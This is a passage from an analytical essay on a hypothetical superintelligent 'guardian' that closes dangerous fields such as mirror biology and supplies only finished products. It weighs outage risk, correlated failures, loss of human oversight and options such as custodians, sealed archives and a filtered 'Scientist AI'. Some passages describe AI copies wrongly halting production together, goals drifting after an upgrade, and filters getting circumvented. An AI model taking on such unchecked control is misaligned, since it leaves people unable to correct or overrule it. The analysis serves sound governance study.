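Solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, would provide a benefit of this kind. The particles would offset the warming effect of greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so people would have to keep replacing the particles as they fell out. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) consider what would happen if the spraying stopped. Computer simulations suggest that temperatures would rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time, until they reached the level they would have reached without it.

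Since everyone would know this, Baum and colleagues expect that people would go to great lengths to keep spraying. The danger comes from a separate disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, that leaves nobody able to spray. The survivors would already be farming by hand, without much fertiliser or fuel. The climate would then change so fast that they might not know which crops to plant from one year to the next, or have the right seeds if they did. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, though they stress how uncertain this is. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, call this kind of danger a latent risk, because it lies dormant until conditions change.

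Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, think that people have exaggerated the danger. About 92 per cent of the particles would still be in the air a month after spraying stopped, and half would remain for more than eight months, so people would have several months to resume before temperatures rose much. Any large country that kept spare aircraft could take over. Even if China or the United States lost 70 per cent of its economy, it could pay for the spraying with less than 1 per cent of what remained. Parker and Irvine conclude that only a global calamity could end the spraying against everyone's wishes.

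Their reassurance depends on a delay before the harm begins and on several parties knowing how to resume. A guardian could provide the delay by letting people stockpile its products. But product-only release is meant to prevent anyone else from knowing how to make those products, so no other party would know how to resume.

#### An outage of four and a half years

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that the guardian stops supplying a cure. The chance that it stops within 500 years is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, make the same calculation for geoengineering and get a 10 per cent chance of failure within a century. If people have six months' stock of the cure when supply stops and need five years to learn how to make it, they will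 be without it for four and a half years.

If a disease would otherwise kill 600,000 people a year, an outage would cause 2.7 million deaths. Without the cure, the disease would kill 300 million people over 500 years. With a 0.1 per cent chance of an outage each year, outages would cause an average of 2,700 deaths a year, compared with 600,000 lives saved. The risk of an outage alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse a life-saving cure, as long as losing the cure leaves people no worse off than they were before they had it.

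An outage might leave people worse off than they were before the cure. Sri Lanka cut its malaria cases from nearly 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, mainly by spraying houses with insecticide. It then stopped spraying, and by 1969 it had about half a million cases. It could resume spraying because the methods were public, and it eventually eliminated the disease. If a guardian's cure became unavailable, a new generation would also have grown up without any immunity from past infections, its doctors would never have treated the disease, and there would be no stock of the older drugs. If ten times as many people died as before, the outage would kill 27 million. That still averages only 27,000 deaths a year, but they would all come within a few years, and the dead would include people expected to invent a replacement.

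The guardian's products would also fail together. A hospital can cope without one drug, but if 10,000 products stopped working in the same year, it might lose its medicines, its water filters and the sealed machines that generate its power. Factories would lose the products they rely on too, so people would have to work out replacements when they could barely run a laboratory. Five years may be too short even for one product. Afrigen took nearly five years to go from a published vaccine sequence to certification for making early trial material, while the rest of the economy worked normally.

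Estrada and colleagues' study suggests that the timing of a failure also matters. They compare geoengineering that might fail with a future in which nobody cuts emissions or sprays particles. If the hidden warming returns within a few years of a failure, spraying is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 0.5 per cent a year. Spraying does worst when the chance is around 3 per cent, because likelier failures tend to come early, while there is still little hidden warming to release. Similarly, if a guardian failed after ten years, many people would remember how to manage without it, but after a century nobody would. Estrada and colleagues also find that if people had 20 years to phase out the spraying, they could tolerate a failure rate of up to 4.5 per cent a year. A guardian could give such warning if it knew it would have to stop, but not if it broke down.

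#### Losing the police as well

When the guardian stopped making products, it would also stop policing the restricted fields, and anyone could then try to build a mirror bacterium. They would start from what people knew when the guardian closed the field, but with better tools, because the neighbouring sciences would have advanced. Doctors and officials would have little idea what to look for. The guardian's detectors might keep working for a while, but nobody could recalibrate them or design new ones for a different organism.

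If the guardian stopped operating, any dangerous material it had made would still be in its sealed facilities, with nobody to keep the pumps running. The Authority planned in 1946 would have left behind stocks of uranium and plutonium that physicists in many countries knew how to handle, but people who broke into an abandoned mirror-biology laboratory to make it safe might not recognise what they found. This is another reason for the guardian never to create an organism that could survive outside the laboratory, even if it is sure it can contain one.

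### How redundant a guardian could be

One reply is that a superintelligence would plan for all this far better than the Byzantine navy or NNSA did. It would keep complete records of every process, and its experts would not retire. It could run copies of itself on every continent, each with its own factories and power supply, so a fire, war or earthquake that destroyed one would not affect the others. If each of five sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, all five would fail in the same year about once in 10 billion years.

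That figure is right only if the failures are independent. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year of something that stops every copy at once, the total chance of losing them all is still about 0.1 per cent, whether there are five sites or five thousand. Computer systems often fail this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed within hours. Airlines and hospitals with plenty of spare computers gained little from them, because the spares ran the same software. Parker and Irvine similarly think that destroying hundreds of geoengineering aircraft at airfields around the world would be very hard, but that a cyberattack might disable the whole fleet.

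An intruder who found a way into one copy of a guardian could probably use it on the others. The copies would also reason alike, so if one wrongly concluded that a drug was too dangerous to keep making, the rest would probably agree, and production would stop everywhere even though nothing had broken. Adding more copies would only make the decision look better supported. The same would be true if an upgrade slightly changed the guardian's goals.

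The guardian could reduce these shared risks by giving part of the work to AI systems with a different design, built and trained separately. But, as with a separate inspector, this would give a thief more places to steal dangerous knowledge from. The guardian could also keep an old version of itself in storage, ready to take over if the current one failed. This would protect against a bad update but not against a mistake that both versions make.

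For the chance of a failure within 500 years to stay at 1 per cent, the yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 50,000. Confirming this by observation with 95 per cent confidence would take 150,000 years without a failure, by the 3/n rule used in drug trials. Running a thousand copies for 150 years would not be a substitute, because the failures that matter are those that would affect all the copies at once. People would have to trust the guardian's estimate of its own reliability.

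Governments have often preferred to pay for a second supplier. Parker and Irvine point out that the European Union, China and Russia each built their own satellite navigation systems, although they could use the American one for free. They did so partly in case the American system failed and partly in case the United States switched it off.

### Living on another's goodwill

Some philosophers would object to depending on the guardian even if it never failed and never switched anything off. In *Republicanism* (1997) the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. He calls such power domination, whether or not anyone uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master always lets him do whatever he likes. The slave still acts by the master's permission, so he has reason to keep the master happy, watch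 his moods and avoid asking for too much.

Patients who relied on a benevolent guardian would receive their medicines every month, and nobody would threaten them, but the supply would continue only because the guardian wished it to. A government that thought one of the guardian's decisions was wrong might keep quiet for fear of losing its supplies, even if the guardian would never have punished it. Its citizens would then have lost a government willing to argue on their behalf, although the guardian had done nothing to them.

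The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have criticised this account of freedom. They argue that the likelihood that somebody will interfere limits a person's freedom, so a master who is almost certain never to interfere takes away almost nothing. On that view, an aligned guardian would hardly limit freedom at all, provided that people knew it was aligned. Their criticism is strongest against the idea that unused power is always harmful. It is weaker where people are unsure of the power-holder's intentions, as the guardian's customers would be, because they would have to act as though interference were possible.

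Pettit thinks that a state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they control how it does so, through elections, courts and open argument. To control a guardian, people would need some way to overrule its decisions, and they could hardly use it sensibly where the reasons for those decisions were secret. They would need this even if the guardian's goals were fixed by design so that it could not turn against people on a whim. Such a guardian would arguably be more like a constitution than a master, but people can read a constitution, challenge a judge's interpretation of it, and amend it.

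### People who are not needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about incentives rather than freedom. It argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse an order. If AI could do all of this more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted, and people would have less to bargain with.

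Kulveit and colleagues' best example is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs to tax its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and ordinary people have less say. The example is suggestive, but some oil-rich countries do not fit it. Norway has remained a democracy, though it was already one long before it found oil in 1969. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI took people's jobs and the state supported them instead, the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes.

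*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of human influence caused by competition among many companies and states, none of which intends it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, but this criticism does not apply here because a guardian could exist only after such progress. The more important difference is that an aligned guardian cares about people because of how its makers built it and does not need their labour. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore does not show that a guardian would neglect people, but it does show that they would have no other way to influence it if its concern for them weakened.

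The argument applies more directly to human governments that handed out the guardian's products. A health minister who controlled the only supply of a cure would have something every voter might need that cost the state nothing to produce, much like oil. The guardian could avoid this by delivering straight to patients, but it would then bypass the patients' elected governments.

Scientists would also lose influence. In 1946 the American government needed the people who had built the bomb, and twelve of them were able to correct what the public had been told about denatured fuel. A guardian would need no human experts in a restricted field, so nobody would be in a position to correct what the public was told about it.

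### What the monopoly adds

Defenders of the policy can reply to these objections that a guardian able to detect and stop dangerous work anywhere already has more power than any government in history. If people have accepted that, it may seem odd to worry about also depending on the guardian for medicine.

Two guardians might both close the field of mirror biology and stop anyone who tries to reopen it, while only one of them does the research and supplies the drugs. That guardian's patients are healthier, but they depend on it every month, whereas the other guardian affects hardly anyone except would-be mirror biologists. The supplier can put pressure on a whole country without using force, by supplying less. Rules could limit its policing, for example by requiring a public hearing before it shuts a laboratory. A rule against shortages is much harder to write, because outsiders can't tell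 whether a factory has closed for necessary maintenance or for some other reason.

If three million people need a drug and the guardian makes enough for one million, somebody must decide whether to treat the sickest first, treat the youngest first, or hold a lottery. Parliaments could go on debating such questions, but only the guardian would know whether it could have made three million doses, and what it would have had to give up to do so. It could also favour one country over another, or withdraw a drug altogether. When Canada stopped supplying India's nuclear programme after India's 1974 test, India found another supplier, but the guardian's customers would have nowhere else to go. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed spreading its international atomic authority's plants among many countries to guard against this kind of control.

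An aligned guardian would not abuse the powers this monopoly gives it, and an extremely powerful one could coerce people without them. The monopoly therefore adds the most risk when law limits the guardian's policing, or when its alignment is good but imperfect. The risk would be smaller if people held large stockpiles, or an archive they could open after a failure, because the guardian would have less to threaten them with.

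The monopoly also makes it harder to find out whether the field needed to be closed. If a guardian only policed mirror biology, patients with untreatable infections would have a strong motive to question its claims of danger, because nobody would be allowed to work on a cure. A guardian that also released a cure would remove that motive. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the US Food and Drug Administration about how slowly it approved new drugs. Some taught themselves virology and clinical trial design, and won seats on the committees that planned the research. Few of them would have done so if a guardian had already given them a cure.

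## Options between product-only release and full disclosure

A guardian could keep mirror biology closed and still teach some of the theory, share its research with a few people, or leave instructions in case it fails. But it is not clear that a guardian needs secrecy at all.

Secrecy seems either unnecessary or too weak to rely on. A guardian that could catch everyone who tried to make a mirror bacterium would not need to keep the science secret. If a few people could get past it, only secrecy would protect everyone else from them, and secrets tend to leak.

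### How secrecy and policing work together

Secrecy and policing can each be partial, though the dilemma treats them as all or nothing, and each can reduce the risk that the other leaves. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) offers a simple model that helps show how. In it, E people each have the means to end civilisation, and each has the same small chance P of using it in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and it has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years.

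To estimate how many people might be able to use some future genetic weapon, the physician Sotos counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. If each of these people had a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe that ended civilisation, there would be an even chance of that happening within four years.

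The model has no separate term for policing, but if the guardian misses a fraction m of the attempts, the formula becomes 0.7/(E × P × m). With 180,000 people who know how to make the weapon and a guardian that misses 1 attempt in 1,000, the figure rises from four years to about 3,900. Without policing, the figure would also be 3,900 years if secrecy cut the number who know to 180. With both, it would be 3.9 million years.

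Secrecy also lets the guardian watch people less closely. Because any work in a closed field is a breach, the guardian need not judge anyone's intentions there, and it can leave biologists in other fields alone. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that thoroughly inspecting everything a country's industry did would generally be an unbearable burden.

This reply to the dilemma fails if the few people who learn the secret are the ones who most want to use it. A group of 180 people who stole the method might be more dangerous than 180,000 who learned it at university. In Sotos's model, a single capable person who is certain to act reduces expected survival time to zero, and only policing can then help.

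The reply also fails if one leak can reach everybody, because the number of people who know could go from 180 back to 180,000 within a week. The guardian therefore needs policing that would be sufficient without secrecy, at least until it has found a defence. Secrecy is useful as a second barrier because it gains time and spares people surveillance, but it is a poor replacement for policing.

### Teaching the theory without the recipes

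The guardian could teach people why things work while withholding the instructions for making them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a similar proposal for the secrets of the atomic bomb, made in December 1945 by a committee of seven that included the wartime heads of all the bomb project's major laboratories. The committee wanted to release general science at once and critical basic theory eventually, but to keep weapon design and plant operation secret unless international controls were working. It thought that releasing the theory would make the United States safer in the long run. The report's consultants took the reason to be that secrecy would hold back American science.

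If a guardian published the theory behind its drugs but not how to make them, doctors could predict side effects, pharmacists could work out which combinations might be harmful, and students could learn the subject. People would still depend on the guardian almost as much as under product-only release, because nobody else could make the drugs.

The theory would also help anyone who wanted a weapon. The consultants explained that it saves a rival time by ruling out unworkable approaches, settling parts of the design, and allowing work on several steps at once. How much time it saves depends on what else the rival lacks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous to reveal. For most countries in 1946, the hardest piece to get was plutonium or enriched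 uranium, so physics lectures gave away little. In a field where the theory is the hardest piece, teaching it would give away most of what the guardian wanted to protect.

An explanation that looks harmless can still be misused. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who knows how a common medicine works might be able to alter a pathogen so that the medicine no longer stops it.

### Waiting until defences exist

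Alternatively, the guardian could publish everything about a field once people had a defence, such as a vaccine that most of them had taken. Software companies already try to repair a flaw before they announce it. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, argues for the same restraint with tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA. He writes that it would be worrying if someone publicised a flaw in such a tool before there was a "patch", or gave the developer an impossible deadline. While they waited, people would be no better off than under product-only release, but afterwards they could study, test and make everything themselves.

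However, secrecy can hinder defensive work. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin neutralised it. Lewis and colleagues explain that this severely limited the number of groups who could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Secrecy had made it harder to discover that the reason for withholding the sequence was wrong.

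Openness can speed up a defence. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which adding one gene to the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, enabled it to kill vaccinated mice. Critics said the paper showed people how to make smallpox resist the vaccine. Some experts replied that it had helped by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs.

These cases count for less against a guardian, which could develop the vaccine and the drugs itself. But it would have no outside laboratory to tell it that a danger was smaller than it thought, and it alone would judge when the defences were ready. In the 1946 negotiations, according to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the Soviet government objected that the United States would keep its bombs until it alone decided that the safeguards were good enough. If no defence were possible in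 a field, the delay would never end, and the policy would be the same as product-only release.

### Admitting a few people

A small group of human scientists could enter the closed field, read the guardian's research and tell the public whether they agreed with its conclusions. The 1946 consultants would probably have insisted on this, because they did not want outside experts shut out even from dangerous work. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a control agency deserved no confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work.

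They also wrote that members of the UN commission had to understand the whole field well enough "to recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". Custodians could not meet that standard if they saw only what the guardian chose to show them. They would need to be free to ask for anything and trained well enough to know what to ask for.

The guardian could share its research with its custodians in stages, as the United States planned to release its atomic secrets. The governments discussing the plan would first have received mainly theory and description, including perhaps a third of the items that the declassification committee wanted to release eventually. The new international Authority would then have received everything about each activity as it took that activity over, starting with uranium mining. Information about weapons could have come last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal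 Report* warned that releasing information too cautiously might prevent the Authority "from ever coming to life". A guardian's custodians might first learn how its products work, then how it makes them, and never how to turn either into a weapon. If something leaked at one stage, the guardian could postpone the next.

Ordinary institutions have found partial access hard to organise. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that an American advisory board recommended publishing the papers without the details that could help someone misuse them. Authorised researchers would have received the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. A few months later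 the board recommended full publication instead, because it had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed. Another reason, according to board member Ken Berns in *One Study, Two Paths*, was that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

A guardian could do that job easily, so the failure is weak evidence against custodians. The custodians are a bigger worry. Suppose there are always 30 of them, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of giving away something dangerous through greed, carelessness or blackmail. The chance of at least one leak in 50 years is about 78 per cent. To bring it down to 14 per cent, the guardian would have to choose people ten times as reliable, or watch them closely enough to have the same effect. Thirty volunteers might accept constant surveillance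 that 180,000 biologists would not. The guardian could also teach each custodian only part of the field, but then no human would understand the whole of it or be able to tell what the guardian had left out.

Far more people could take part if the guardian built sealed laboratories like Drexler's, where they could do any experiment they liked but take nothing physical out. Students could repeat classic experiments, and toxicologists could study a drug's mechanism directly. Practice would give visitors a better understanding of the field than reading alone. But they would also remember what they learned. In mirror biology, an ordinary laboratory might be enough to make the dangerous organisms, so people trained in a sealed laboratory might be able to make them after they left.

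### Archives that open if the guardian fails

The guardian could leave full instructions for its products in a locked archive. It might send the lock a signal every day, and the lock would open after a year without one. Until then, the archive would not help anyone understand or test the products.

The guardian would have to stop people from opening the archive early. If one person held the key, the archive's security would depend on that person, so the guardian could divide the key among several people, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through her point can cross the axis at any height. More complicated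 curves can require three or more holders.

The guardian still has to decide how many holders it should take to open the archive. Suppose twelve governments hold a piece each. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to open the archive early, and a 20 per cent chance of having lost its piece by the time the guardian fails. If any four can open the archive, there is about a 21 per cent chance that enough would be willing to open it early, but less than a 0.01 per cent chance that too few pieces survive. If it takes seven, the chance of early opening falls to 0.4 per cent, but the chance that too few pieces survive rises to about 2 per cent. These figures assume that the governments' decisions are independent of each other, and so are their losses. Allies might agree to open the archive together, and a war that destroyed the guardian would probably destroy several pieces too.

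An archive set to open if the guardian failed would give people a reason to attack the guardian, or to block its signal so that it seemed to have failed. A year's delay between losing the signal and opening the archive would give others time to notice the attack or the blocked signal. The archive would open when the guardian was no longer policing, so the safest contents would be instructions for detectors, defences and products that people could make without any hazardous step.

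Even then, the instructions might leave out something whose importance nobody had noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank. The surest way to find out whether an archive is complete is to let people try to use it, which would reveal its contents.

### Stocks and local machines

Keeping spare products is simpler than keeping instructions. If hospitals held several years' supply of a drug and the guardian failed, people would have that long to find a replacement. But large stocks of a dangerous product are a risk. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) advised keeping stockpiles of nuclear bomb material as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed, since a large stock was worth seizing. A drug that is harmless in bulk needs no such limit, but the enzyme that dissolves plastic does, because a town could use its five-year supply for cleaning the river to destroy cables instead.

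Local machines that make only approved products, like Drexler's limited assemblers, would last longer than a stockpile of finished products. A hospital could supply one with ordinary ingredients without waiting for deliveries, although it would still need the guardian for repairs. But unlike a pill, a machine that makes pills contains the method for making the drug. The guardian could reduce the risk by choosing designs that are easy to check. The consultants thought that their Authority might leave some uranium deposits in the ground because the mines would be too hard to audit. Similarly, a guardian could reject an efficient machine because nobody could tell from its supplies what it had been making.

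### An end date or a human review

Goertzel's AI Nanny would have given up control within 200 years. A guardian could instead promise to reopen each field on a fixed date, or to let people review the closure every 20 years. With a fixed date, nobody would have to be persuaded to reopen the field. Young people would also have a reason to study neighbouring subjects, because they might one day work in the closed one. But the defences might not be ready in time, and anyone planning to misuse the knowledge would know when to expect it.

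A review could take account of the defences, but someone would have to carry it out. The 1946 consultants suggested that a UN body might oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They left open who should be able to redraw the line between safe and dangerous, and whether some of those decisions needed individual nations' approval.

With a guardian, a binding vote could let people reopen a field that the guardian knows to be catastrophic, perhaps because it could not safely explain the danger. If the vote is only advisory, people have no control.

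One compromise is to make closed fields slow to reopen, because people can correct a closure that lasts too long but not a disclosure that comes too soon. For example, a parliament might have to vote twice, ten years apart, to reopen a field. Between the votes, the guardian could look for a defence, and custodians could tell the public whether they agreed with its warnings.

### An AI that explains but does not act

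*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. This is nearly the reverse of the guardian, which does the research, runs the factories, polices the world and explains as little as possible. One part of the Scientist AI would produce theories about the causes of what people have observed, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability of a given answer to a question. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, which is meant to stop it from forming long-term plans. In research, it would suggest the experiments most likely to show which of several theories is right, and people would do them.

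A system that explained its answers would give people understanding instead of the products the guardian gives them. They could question each step of an explanation, and they would have to build the factories themselves. They could also write the answers down and keep using them if the system stopped working. But someone else would have to do the policing.

An AI that only answers questions would be dangerous in a restricted field. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to design biological weapons, or could in effect turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and following the answers. They suggest that a second copy of the system should estimate the risk of each answer and block those with a risk above a set threshold. They add that technical safeguards would not be enough without laws and treaties.

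In a restricted field the filter would have to block most of the interesting answers, so people would lack the understanding, as they do under product-only release, and would lack the products too. A filter that judges one answer at a time can also let through a large total risk. If it allowed every answer with less than a one in a million chance of leading to a catastrophe, and people asked ten million questions a year, it could allow up to ten expected catastrophes a year. The proposal therefore suits the fields that a guardian leaves open better than those it closes.

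### The options compared

The table compares each option with product-only release.

| Option | Leakage | Testing | Understanding | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory without recipes | Higher, especially where the theory is the hardest part | Better, since outsiders can predict harms | Much better | Almost the same |
| Disclosure once defences exist | The same at first, then high but less harmful | Better after disclosure | Restored after disclosure | Lower after disclosure |
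| Human custodians | Higher, and rising with their number and time | Better, if the public trusts them | Better for a few people | Lower if they learn how to make the products |
| Sealed laboratories | High where knowledge alone is enough | Much better | Much better | Almost the same |
| Sealed archive | Low unless someone opens it early | The same | The same until it opens | Lower if people can follow the instructions |
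| Stocks | Almost the same | The same | The same | Lower for as long as the stock lasts |
| Local machines | Higher, since each contains the method | The same | The same | Lower until the machines wear out |
| End date or human review | High if the field reopens | Better if the field reopens | Restored if the field reopens | Lower if the field reopens |
| Scientist AI | High unless the filter works very well | Better | Much better | Much lower, since people make the products |

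Nearly everything that restores understanding or reduces dependence on the guardian also increases leakage. People who understand a product can vary and extend it, and in a restricted field some of the variations are weapons. Doing without the guardian requires someone else who can make what it makes. Delayed disclosure avoids part of the problem by making a leak less harmful. Stockpiles of the products avoid most of it, because they give people more of something they already have.

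### One medicine under two options

Suppose the guardian supplies a long mirror protein that cures a blood infection. It makes the protein with mirror ribosomes in a sealed facility, and three million patients a year need one gram each.

A year's supply for the whole world weighs three tonnes, so a five-year stock would weigh 15 tonnes and be easy to store. If hospitals always used the oldest doses first, each dose would be five years old when a patient took it, so the drug would have to keep for at least that long. A chemist could learn no more from the stock than from a single dose. Local machines would be much riskier, because each would contain mirror ribosomes. If 500 hospitals each had a machine, and each machine had a 0.01 per cent chance per year of having working ribosomes stolen from it, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be about 39 per cent. For this drug, the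 guardian should supply stocks and keep the machines to itself.

The guardian could publish how the drug works in the body, so custodians would mainly be useful for knowing how to make it. If the guardian failed, the stock would give them five years to train others and restart production.

Suppose that if the guardian failed and there were no custodians, the world would go without the drug for five years after the stock ran out, and 300,000 people would die of the infection in each of those years. If the guardian has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 5 per cent chance of failing within 50 years, so custodians would prevent an average of about 73,000 deaths over that period. Twelve custodians, each with a 0.01 per cent chance per year of leaking the method, would create about a 6 per cent chance of a leak over the same 50 years. If a leak could kill all eight billion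 people, custodians would prevent more deaths than they caused, on average, only if fewer than about 1 leak in 6,000 did so.
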